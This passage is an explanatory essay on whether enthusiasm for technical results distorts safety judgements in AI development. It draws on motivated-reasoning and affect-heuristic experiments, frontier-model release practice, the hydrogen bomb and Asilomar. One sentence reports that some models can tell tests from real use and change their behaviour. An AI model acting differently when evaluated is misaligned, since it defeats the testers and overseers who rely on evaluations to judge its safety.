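# Whether enthusiasm for technical results distorts safety judgement in AI research

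## What the claim says and how it can be tested

The people who build AI systems usually also judge whether those systems are safe enough to build and release. A common worry is that researchers who are excited by what a new system can do will underestimate its risks, and so go ahead before anyone has assessed those risks properly. This claim is causal, so establishing it requires showing that excitement changed the researchers' judgement, not just that excited researchers built a dangerous system.

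The claim covers two decisions. A team may keep developing a system before anyone knows what dangers it will bring, or it may release a finished system to the public before assessing it. The decision to keep developing is harder to judge in hindsight, because at that stage there is no system to test, and building one may be the only way to learn the risks. By the time of release, testers can examine the system, and there is often a dated record of who knew what.

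Enthusiasm here means positive feeling about a technical result for its own sake, apart from any money or standing it may bring. A safety judgement is an estimate of how likely and how bad a system's harms are, plus the decision based on that estimate. Distortion is the difference between someone's judgement and the one a competent person with no stake would reach from the same evidence. A low estimate of risk is therefore not distorted if the evidence supports it, even if the person who made it is enthusiastic about the result.

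In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind current AI, described something close to the claim in his own thinking. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns about losing control of superhuman AI. He wrote that he understood the arguments but went on feeling good about his own research, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. However, he wrote this after changing his mind, and his earlier view was reasonable because the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that human-level AI seemed decades or centuries off. ChatGPT's performance changed his mind. He first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was impressed, and he came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He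 then signed a public letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. In this one person's account, feeling good about his work went with neglect of the risk, but his admiration for a technical result made him more alarmed.

### Motivated reasoning

Psychologists usually explain such neglect as motivated reasoning, in which people search for and weigh evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want. The standard account, Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), separates the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular answer. Kunda argued that people who want a particular answer cannot simply choose to believe it. They try to build a justification that would persuade a "dispassionate observer", and they draw the conclusion only if they can find enough to support it. The bias enters during the search, when people ask themselves whether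 the thing they hope for is true, recall facts that fit, and do not notice that the opposite question would have brought other facts to mind.

One of her experiments shows how researchers can separate the effect of what people want to be true from the effect of what they already believe. Subjects read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine, and so had more to lose if the article was right, found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men presumably hold the same prior beliefs about caffeine, but heavy and light consumers among them showed no such difference. Even among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious.

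If Kunda is right, distortion in a competent AI laboratory would look like a careful argument and rarely like recklessness. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, make this point about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers who write one for their own system may be trying to show that it is safe when they should be finding out whether it is. They might, for example, test a model's hacking ability on tasks that are unlikely to reveal it. Barrett and colleagues infer this danger from psychology and do not report any case of a company doing this.

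The same account also limits the distortion, since strong enough evidence of danger should stop even an enthusiast. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the research since Kunda, reports that the effect seems most common where information is ambiguous and easy to distort. It also reports that psychologists have replicated the basic effect many times, across topics and study designs. It is less clear what triggers the effect. Kunda's definition covers any wish about the outcome, which could include simple enjoyment of what one is doing. Other psychologists suspect that a wish biases reasoning only when it touches a person's identity. On this view, a coffee drinker resists bad news about coffee because being a coffee drinker is part of who she is. If they are right, a researcher's sense of being the person who built something could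 matter more than delight in the thing itself. Bengio's explanation of his own case points the same way, since he wrote mostly about the pain of doubting the worth of one's work.

Scientific training does not seem to remove the problem. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how people evaluate evidence, says in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that some research has found expert scientists skewing their careful evaluations of evidence towards the exciting conclusions they hoped to confirm. This bias is closer to enthusiasm than anything in the caffeine experiment, although exciting conclusions can also advance a scientist's career.

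### How a frontier model reaches the public

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of data, then refines it for particular tasks in a stage called post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly rely on post-training for improvements. The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards, and presents the findings to senior managers, who decide whether to release the model. Some of the risk begins before release, because staff may well already be using the model inside the company.

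Many developers have a safety framework, a written policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one in which a leadership team requests more testing, requires further safeguards or approves the model. The company also promises to stop development if a model reaches a critical level of risk that the company cannot reduce. The evaluation praises the procedure but recommends more detail on who makes these decisions and when. Without that detail, it is hard to tell whether the managers decided before or after the tests.

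A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. It is often the best public evidence about a release, but the developer who writes it has the largest stake in that release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that organisations have adopted such documentation unevenly and that most do not list possible misuses systematically.

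Iterative deployment means releasing systems, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. It fits a wider practice, described in the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), of combining safeguards during training, at deployment and in later monitoring so that the failure of any one does less damage. Iterative deployment complicates the claim about release, because a developer who follows it will always release before the assessment is complete, since public use is part of the assessment. This is reasonable when harms are small, visible and reversible, but a poor approach when a single failure could be very large. The fact that a company released a model with open questions is therefore weak evidence for the claim unless we know which questions were open.

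### Distortion in numbers

A simple rule makes the idea of distortion more exact. Let B be the benefit of releasing a system, p the probability that it causes some serious harm, and L the size of that harm in the same units as B. Risk, as Barrett and colleagues note, is often taken to be the product of probability and severity, so the expected harm is p × L. The developer should release if

B > p × L.

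Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model would bring a benefit (B) of 10 and carry a 1.5% probability (p) of a harm (L) of 1,000. The expected harm is 15, which exceeds the benefit, so the developer should hold the model back. Now suppose that enthusiasm makes the benefit look 20% larger and the harm look 30% less likely.

| Judgement | B | p | p × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
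| Undistorted | 10 | 1.5% | 15 | hold |
| Benefit 20% too high | 12 | 1.5% | 15 | hold |
| Probability 30% too low | 10 | 1.05% | 10.5 | hold |
| Both errors | 12 | 1.05% | 10.5 | release |

Neither error alone changes the decision, but together they lead the developer to release a model whose expected harm exceeds its benefit by 5. The two errors could plausibly occur together, because one feeling could produce both. Psychologists use the term "affect heuristic" for judging both the risk and the benefit of something by how one feels about it.

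With both errors in place, the developer releases any system whose expected harm is less than 1.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.71, times its benefit. The decision is wrong only for systems whose expected harm is between 1 and 1.71 times the benefit. An unbiased developer would also release safer systems and withhold more dangerous ones, so the distortion would go unnoticed in those cases, even though the people involved are just as biased.

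The rule leaves out the option of waiting, which is often the real alternative to release. A few more weeks of testing might do little harm and narrow the estimate of p considerably. The rule also assumes that somebody knows p, but for a frontier model nobody can tell 1.5% from 1.05%, and competent people with no stake in the decision would disagree by far more than that. Researchers can therefore seldom compare the developer's estimate with the correct one, so evidence of distortion has to come mostly from how people reached the decision.

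### Five rival explanations

A developer can release a dangerous system for reasons unrelated to enthusiasm. The five most important are money, competition, ignorance of the risks, selection of optimists, and a reasoned decision to accept the risk. Each affects a different part of the release rule.

Financial interest changes whose benefits and harms a developer counts. If the developer collects the whole benefit of 10 but would bear only a tenth of the loss, its own expected harm is 1.5, and release looks like an easy choice even if its estimate of p is correct. There is some evidence that commercial interest steers attention this way. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who develop agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), found that developers were motivated to address risks tied to the product's success, but less motivated to address risks that competed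 with product goals, raised costs or seemed to be someone else's responsibility. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) goes further and argues that AI researchers' livelihoods give them a conflict of interest that any ethics panel would flag. Money can also bias the estimate of p itself, through the process Kunda described. Evidence of motivated reasoning is therefore not enough to show the influence of enthusiasm, since a person can want a system to be safe because it is beautiful or because it will make money.

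Competition changes what happens if the developer holds back. Suppose a rival is about to release something similar, so that restraint would prevent only half of the expected harm. The relevant figure is then 7.5 and no longer 15, and a developer with perfectly accurate beliefs releases. (Whether the rival really is about to do so is, of course, a belief that people can also hold because it suits them.)

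In the case of ignorance, the developer's figure for p is wrong, but not because of wishful thinking. Such honest errors are easy to make. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus in a field that changes quickly. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, so a team could run every test in good faith and still get a figure that is too low.

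A selection effect shapes a group's opinion through who joins and who stays, without any member changing their mind. For example, if five researchers put p at 0.5% and five put it at 2.5%, their average is 1.5% and they withhold the model. If the five worried ones then resign, the average falls to 0.5% and the remaining five release it. Enthusiasm may have drawn the optimists to the laboratory, but it didn't distort anyone's reasoning.

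Finally, the developer may have estimated the risk correctly and accepted it because the benefit really was 20 and not 10. Critics may think the decision was wrong, or that the developer had no right to make it for other people. Those objections are to the developer's values or authority, and would hold even if its estimates were perfect.

A bad outcome doesn't show which of these explanations is right. At p = 0.5% the expected harm is 5 and release is correct, yet one such release in 200 still ends in the full harm. At p = 1.5% release is a mistake, but more than 98 times in 100 it causes no harm. A disaster is three times as likely after the mistaken release as after the correct one, so it is some evidence of a mistake, but it supports greed, ignorance and a biased estimate equally. A release that causes no harm is even weaker evidence of whether the decision was right.

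### Four tests

Since outcomes are such weak evidence, the more useful evidence is the order of events and how people treated what they knew. Four questions help uncover it.

One test is whether people made the decision before the safety assessment. If a company announced a launch date before its testers reported, the tests had little chance to alter the result. Kunda's review describes experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people showed less bias if they were led to expect, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgements to others. Learning this after seeing the evidence, but before giving a judgement, made no difference. A safety review that begins once a team has formed its view may therefore come too late. An early decision shows that the assessment had little influence, but it doesn't show that enthusiasm was the cause, because money and competition also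 produce deadlines.

One way to test the claim is to see whether researchers check unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. Kunda describes a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Subjects found more fault with the methods of whichever study contradicted them, citing small samples or missing controls. An AI company would be doing the same if it reran a test three times after an alarming result but accepted a reassuring result the first time. Hutmacher and colleagues warn that uneven scrutiny can be rational, because someone with good grounds for a belief should expect contrary evidence to contain more flaws. It is stronger evidence of bias when people accept a method for a welcome result and reject the same method for an unwelcome one.

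One test is whether people with different stakes judge the same evidence differently. Kunda recommended this comparison and used the men in her caffeine experiment to make it. For AI, one might compare a development team with outside testers who read the same results. But people usually already believe what they want to be true, so either the belief or the wish could explain their verdict. Hutmacher and colleagues call this problem observational equivalence. They describe a 2024 experiment in which Celniker and Ditto asked participants separately what they believed and what they wanted, and hid the findings of a fictitious study from some of those grading its methods. Both beliefs and wishes biased the grades. Real release decisions lack these controls. Outside testers may also know the system less well, and critics can have reputations to protect too.

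The most direct test of enthusiasm's effect is whether people judge more exciting results to be less risky. Scientists whose findings heise online reports say that gains in performance also amplify potential risks, so an undistorted assessor should usually judge the more impressive of two systems to be the more dangerous. If people judge it safer, and the developer has added no safeguards that would explain this, then reasoned acceptance is a poor explanation, because accepting a risk does not make it smaller. The answer can also count against the claim, as it does with Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT. Financial motives are difficult to rule out because exciting results tend to sell, so the effect of enthusiasm should be easiest to see in work from which the scientists did not expect to profit.

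## The hydrogen bomb and the "technically sweet" design

The physicists who worked on the American hydrogen bomb had little money to gain from it. Their case also produced the best-known phrase behind the claim that technical enthusiasm distorts judgement. In 1954 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory that built the atomic bomb, told a government hearing that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He had advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 but stopped opposing it in 1951, after other physicists found a much better design. The remark is easy to read as an admission that an elegant idea distorted his judgement.

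### The advice of 1949

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei (fission). A hydrogen bomb also joins light nuclei (fusion), which requires a temperature so high that only a fission bomb could supply it. Physicists had discussed such a weapon, the "Super", since 1942, and Edward Teller championed it at Los Alamos. It became an urgent question in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Herbert York, who later directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, lists other shocks of the period in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975): a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet blockade of Berlin and the Communist victory in China.

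The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee met under Oppenheimer's chairmanship on 29 and 30 October, and no member was willing to endorse the effort. The members did not object to nuclear weapons as such, and in the same report they asked for more fissionable material, more work on tactical atomic weapons, and a "booster" programme that would use a little fusion to strengthen fission bombs.

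Some of their reasons were technical. The Super would almost certainly need tritium, a form of hydrogen that the United States would have to make in reactors. Only a full test would show whether a given model worked, and many tests might be necessary. It was unclear whether the weapon would do more damage per dollar than fission bombs. Even so, the committee thought that an "imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years.

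The members set out their other reasons, which were moral, in two annexes. Oppenheimer and five others wrote that the dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage, that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide", and that nobody should ever produce it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the weapon. Both groups argued that if the Soviet Union built a Super anyway, the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

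A witness called by the government's lawyer in 1954 testified that two committee members, Rabi and Lee DuBridge, had seemed enthusiastic about the project in early October 1949 and had later changed their views "quite drastically". The lawyer's questions implied that Oppenheimer had persuaded them to change their minds. Any enthusiasm they had did not stop them from signing a severe warning by the end of the month. The committee discussed the matter again in December, and no member wanted to change position.

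### A design that worked

In a report that the State Department later printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners said they could not finally resolve the problem of the Super among themselves. President Truman settled it on 31 January 1950, when he directed the Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb.

At that point nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. The existing idea was to use a fission bomb to heat one end of a mass of deuterium, another form of hydrogen, and let the burning spread through the rest. During 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that ignition would take far more tritium than Teller had assumed. They also found that the burning would probably die out, because the hot fuel would lose energy faster than fusion replaced it. A neutron in a reactor can make one atom of tritium, with a mass of about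 3, or one atom of plutonium, with a mass of 239, so making each kilogram of tritium meant giving up roughly 80 kilograms of plutonium that could have gone into ordinary atomic bombs.

Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a way round this. Their design used the energy of a fission bomb to compress a separate store of fusion fuel before igniting it. Teller saw that radiation from the fission explosion could compress the fuel. Dense fuel reacts faster and loses less of its energy before the bomb flies apart, so the burning could sustain itself without a large supply of tritium. The physicists who reviewed the idea at Princeton that June, including Oppenheimer, agreed that it should go ahead. Hans Bethe, who had turned down Teller's invitation to join the project in 1949, also worked on the new design.

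The United States tested the first full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, about three years after the committee had estimated a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The explosion was equivalent to some 10 million tons of TNT, or around 700 times the Hiroshima bomb. The committee had foreseen this scale when it advised against developing the weapon, which it expected to be "some hundreds of times" as powerful as existing ones.

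### Oppenheimer's explanation

Oppenheimer used the phrase "technically sweet" on 13 April 1954, the second day of a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb was part of the case against him. According to a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, scientists discussed the charge that he had lacked "enthusiasm" for the project in most of the protests they released that June.

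Oppenheimer was considering whether his committee would have given the same advice in 1949 if it had known what physicists knew by early 1951. He said he could not well imagine that the tone of the report would have been the same. In his account, people pursue a technically sweet idea and argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success. He thought scientists had treated the atomic bomb the same way.

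Later in the hearing the chairman of the board, Gordon Gray, asked whether Oppenheimer's concern about the hydrogen bomb had grown as the weapon became more practicable. That would have been sensible, since a weapon's dangers matter more if it is going to work. Oppenheimer answered that the opposite was true. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" that did not make much technical sense, so it had been possible to argue that the country shouldn't want the bomb even if it could have it. By 1951 the programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The remaining problem, he said, was the military, political and humane one of what to do with the weapon.

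Oppenheimer said this while under attack, about events three years earlier. He had a reason to present his earlier opposition as a technical matter that any loyal physicist would have dropped once the facts changed. In cross-examination, printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the government's lawyer told him that his annex had said the bomb should never be produced. Oppenheimer agreed that this opposed the programme itself and not just a crash effort.

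### Enthusiasm against the other explanations

The committee had opposed the Super on both technical and moral grounds. With the new design of 1951, the concern about tritium lost most of its force, as did the complaint that nobody could tell whether a model would work, so it was reasonable to drop the technical objections. But the committee already thought the bomb was more likely than not to be possible, and its moral argument did not depend on failure. A weapon of unlimited power is a greater danger to civilians if it works, so the new design should have made the moral objections more pressing. The best evidence in this case that enthusiasm influenced judgement is Oppenheimer's testimony, which implies that, for him at least, the moral case against building the bomb lost its force along with the technical one.

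Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* offers a rival explanation, attributing Oppenheimer's reversal largely to his belief that the Soviets would inevitably build the weapon. The new design gave him a reason to believe this, since a design that works for one group of physicists will work for another. Such a belief could change the decision without changing the estimate of the bomb's harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that building the bomb brings a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 15, and let q be the chance that the Soviets build one whatever the Americans do. Restraint then prevents only (1 − q) × 15 of the harm. If q is 20%, restraint prevents 12, which is more than the benefit of building, so the Americans should hold back. If q is 60%, it prevents only 6, so they should build.

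The Soviets tested a small fusion weapon in 1953 and a full one in 1955, so a higher q was realistic. That does not fully explain the change, though, because in 1949 the committee had allowed for a Soviet Super and still advised against an American one. If ordinary atomic bombs were a sufficient deterrent then, a better hydrogen bomb design did not make them less sufficient. York, who had spent years building hydrogen bombs, concluded that the committee's original opposition had been basically correct.

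Truman's order is a simpler explanation than enthusiasm for the design. When the new design appeared, the government had been committed to the hydrogen bomb for more than a year, and the physicists' views no longer determined whether it would be pursued. A scientist could think the order mistaken and still judge that the country was better off with a good design than a bad one. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, also made the world look more dangerous. Bethe later gave the war as a reason for joining the work, and said that he had hoped to prove the weapon impossible.

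The physicists could change sides without thinking that the bomb had become less destructive, and Oppenheimer never said that he thought it had. He was still worried about the weapon after seeing the "technically sweet" design, and in 1952 he chaired a State Department panel that favoured postponing the first test in the hope of an agreement with the Soviets. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that enthusiasm made people underestimate the danger. It gives more support to the idea that a good design made people stop asking whether to build the bomb and start asking what to do with it afterwards. Such a shift would also lead people to build dangerous systems, even if they estimated the risk accurately.

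### Two cases of caution

Los Alamos offers a counterexample to Oppenheimer's rule about excited scientists. In 1942 Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite fusion in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the project, took it very seriously. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the view that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Bethe soon found reasons to think it could not happen. In a 1991 interview, excerpted by undefined314 on Physics Forums, Bethe recalled that Teller also gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, who showed that igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly impossible".

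The surviving written argument is report LA-602, which Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin completed in 1946, the year after the first nuclear test. For a fire to spread through the air, each newly heated region must produce energy faster than it radiates it away. The physicists therefore calculated the ratio of energy lost to energy produced, which would have to fall below 1 for the atmosphere to burn. Where they were unsure of the physics, they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers", for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than measurements of similar reactions suggested. Even on these assumptions, the ratio never fell below about 1.6, which it reached only at around 100 billion degrees.

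They then asked what it would take to reach such a temperature. A fire could sustain itself only in a sphere of air more than 50 metres in radius, and heating that much air would take over a million kilograms of bomb material, even at perfect efficiency. The device in the first test held about 6 kilograms of plutonium. They still ended the report by requesting further work, because the argument was complicated and its experimental basis was poor.

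This is close to the opposite of motivated reasoning. The person most enthusiastic about fusion weapons raised the danger, assigned a colleague to study it, and put his name to a calculation that leaned towards alarm. However, the check took little effort and its answer was welcome. Nobody at Los Alamos had to decide whether to abandon the bomb because of an unfavourable result, so we can't tell from this episode whether they would have accepted one. Careful physicists also made mistakes. In March 1954, a few weeks before the hearing, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that exploded with about two and a half times the expected force and spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, an error that seems to have come from ignorance of the physics rather than excitement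 about it.

Molecular biologists made a greater sacrifice in 1974. They had just learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, which promised to help them study almost every question in genetics. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or new resistance to antibiotics, might escape and infect people. That July, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some of these experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done much to invent the technique, both signed. As far as anyone knows, researchers respected the pause.

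In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work could proceed in an ordinary laboratory with modest safeguards, riskier work needed sealed facilities and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments had to wait. The American government turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than Berg's group had feared.

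These biologists were as excited by their discovery as any physicist was by the 1951 design, yet they argued about what to do before they had succeeded technically. Self-interest may have helped. Lawyers at Asilomar warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents, and many participants feared that legislators would impose harsher rules if they did nothing. Waiting also had less serious consequences than it would have had with the bomb. It delayed some experiments by months, most laboratories in the field knew each other, and cloning genes first would not have let a hostile country win a war. Competition and government orders explain the difference between the two cases at least as well as the strength of the scientists' feelings does.

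### The phrase in AI research

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies systems such as ChatGPT, is the best-known AI researcher to have used Oppenheimer's phrase. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to paraphrase it when people asked how he could work on a potentially dangerous technology. The San Juan Daily Star's reprint of the article adds, "He does not say that anymore". The New Yorker reported a similar remark from 2015 in a profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Hinton expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, and when Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The 2015 remark is better evidence than the 2023 interview because he made it while he was still doing the work.

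It is still evidence of the same thing as Oppenheimer's testimony. Hinton expected governments to do serious harm with AI, but discovery mattered more to him. By his own later account, he did underestimate how soon AI might rival human intelligence, and he changed his mind as the technology progressed. By 2023 he thought that the systems were surpassing the brain in some respects, and he found the previous five years of change "scary". Impressive results made him more worried, as they did Yoshua Bengio.

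Hinton offered a second justification in 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes him consoling himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. This argument from competition can be true whether or not the person making it enjoys the research. Money may be another motive. *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a meeting with a senior person at an AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. Nielsen, a physicist who has worked at Los Alamos and in AI, asked why this person worked there, and the person replied that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Nielsen has had milder versions of this conversation several times and finds that the justifications too often seem self-serving or self-deceiving.

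The comparison with the hydrogen bomb holds in one important respect. The 1949 committee said that nobody could explore the weapon without developing and testing it, and AI developers often face the same difficulty. The comparison is weak in other respects. The committee could see no peaceful use for a Super, whereas an AI system may be valuable to millions of people, so a researcher has a stronger reason to go ahead with it. The physicists also had a good idea of how much damage their bomb would do, and disagreed mainly about whether anyone should have it. AI researchers disagree about the size of the danger itself, so a researcher's feelings about a system can affect the estimate much more.

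## Experiments on how liking a technology changes its judged risk

Oppenheimer and Hinton were describing their own motives, which people often misjudge. Psychologists have run experiments on the narrower question of whether people who come to like a technology also come to think it safer. The best-known explanation for this effect is the affect heuristic. It doesn't require people to have a stake in the technology, or even to wish it were safe, so it is the simplest way enthusiasm alone could distort a safety judgement.

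### Why people rate useful technologies as safe

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, explain why risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together. Highly beneficial activities may carry high or low risk, but an activity with few benefits is unlikely to be very risky, because society would have banned it if it were. The riskier activities that remain therefore tend to be the more useful ones.

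People's ratings show the opposite pattern, with higher risk going with lower benefit. They tend to rate smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as the reverse. This pattern alone doesn't prove that anyone is making a mistake. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues, 2020) reports Swedish students' ratings of 64 activities on scales from 1 to 7. Cocaine scored 6.2 for risk and 1.6 for benefit, while reading scored 1.4 and 6.1. Those are sensible answers, and any list that includes both cocaine and reading will tend to produce a negative correlation. It would be better evidence of bias if the people who rated a particular technology as more useful also rated it as safer than other people did. An experiment that changes one judgement and measures the other is better still.

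In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that the pattern was linked to how people felt about an activity. Those who liked it tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and those who disliked it did the opposite. In *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (2003), Slovic, Finucane and colleagues describe how this could work. Over a lifetime, people come to attach good or bad feelings to their mental images of things. When someone mentions nuclear power, the listener recalls these images and feelings before having weighed the risks or benefits. Judging the risk from the overall feeling is easier than going through the accidents and safeguards. The listener uses the same feeling to judge the benefit, so a good feeling raises the judged benefit and lowers the judged risk. The feeling can be a "faint whisper of emotion", much weaker than fear or joy.

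A rival explanation that does not involve feelings is that people may decide whether a technology is worth having on balance, then report that verdict whether they are asked about risk or benefit. Skagerlund and colleagues ruled out a related possibility, that people adjust their second rating to fit their first. They asked one group of adults only about risk and another only about benefit. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.86, almost the same as the −0.85 for a third group that rated both. However, each group could still have been reporting a net verdict.

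### Finucane's two experiments

If feeling is a shortcut, people should rely on it more when they have little time to think. Finucane and colleagues tested this on 54 psychology students in Western Australia, who rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. Twenty-eight of the students had 5.2 seconds for each item, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

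For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students. It averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. The difference was largest for alcoholic drinks, where the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and +0.07 without it. Hurried students who saw more benefit in alcohol tended to see less risk in it, while the two ratings were almost unrelated among the others. The researchers also calculated each student's own correlation across 21 of the items, leaving out cigarettes and solar power, whose extreme ratings had a large influence. These correlations averaged −0.45 under pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05) on a one-sided test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction.

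The experiment gives moderate support to the idea that haste strengthens the link between judged risk and judged benefit. Each group had fewer than 30 students, so the correlations for single items are imprecise, and the difference was statistically significant for only five of the 23 items. Haste might also make people rely on an overall judgement of whether a technology is worthwhile, so the result doesn't isolate feeling as the cause. The unhurried students also answered quickly, taking about 5.5 seconds per risk rating, compared with 4.4 seconds for the hurried group. Rushed safety testing at an AI company, such as OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o in 2024, is a different problem because it prevents testers from gathering evidence, whereas the hurried students only had about a second less to think about each item.

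The second experiment tests the causal claim more directly. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon (the paper gives both 213 and 219) rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. One group read that the benefits were high, another that they were low, a third that the risks were high, and a fourth that the risks were low.

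Each text covered either risk or benefit, but not both. The high-benefit text on nuclear power described an almost unlimited supply of electricity that did not depend on imported oil, and left out accidents and waste. The low-risk text described a good safety record and left out how useful the electricity was. Finucane and colleagues reasoned that students thinking analytically would have little reason to change the rating that the text did not address, while students relying on an overall feeling would change both.

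Students who read that nuclear power was low in risk lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing new about benefits. Across the four texts and three technologies, the average rating for whichever attribute the text left out, risk or benefit, moved in the predicted direction in ten of twelve cases. Both exceptions came from texts that described benefits as low.

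Individual students were less consistent than these averages suggest. The texts changed the rating they were meant to change only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 23%, and stayed the same in 31%.

### A larger replication

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people, half American and half British. They used the original texts, registered their plans in advance, and accounted statistically for each person giving several ratings. The table gives the average change, on a ten-point scale, in the rating that each text did not address.

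| What people read | Rating not addressed | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |

The first row is the most relevant to the claim about AI researchers. Participants learned only that a technology was more useful than they had thought, and they concluded that it was also less dangerous. A team that has just watched an impressive demonstration but has not yet seen safety results is in a similar position. The effect was modest, about six tenths of a point, but it came from reading a single paragraph about a technology that most participants had probably known about for years.

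One of the four predicted effects did not appear. People who read that a technology had few benefits rated its benefits lower, but they did not think it riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of low benefits may be too dull to produce much feeling, or that people know useless technologies are rarely dangerous. Either way, a single feeling that drives both ratings can't fully explain the results. The missing effect matters less for the claim about enthusiasm, because that claim concerns technologies that impress people.

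A larger problem is that the replication doesn't show that feelings caused the changes. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge this and say the same is true of the original experiment. Some participants may have taken "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. The high-benefit text said that nuclear power already supplied a substantial share of American electricity, so other participants may have reasonably inferred that regulators would have closed the plants if they were very dangerous. Efendic and colleagues also cite newer research in which the examples people could recall influenced their risk judgements more than their feelings did.

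The replication also measured general mood, as distinct from liking a technology. Among the American participants, the inverse relation between the two ratings was somewhat stronger in those who reported feeling better, perhaps because cheerful people rely more on their first impressions. But an earlier experiment by Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues found that putting people in a bad mood also strengthened the relation, and too few of the American participants felt bad for the replication to test this. It is therefore unclear whether general excitement in a laboratory would make its members less careful.

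### Whether experts are immune

The people in these experiments knew little about the technologies they were rating. Experts can draw on knowledge as well as feeling, so their judgements might be less prone to the effect. Slovic has tested this with toxicologists, who estimate how harmful chemicals are.

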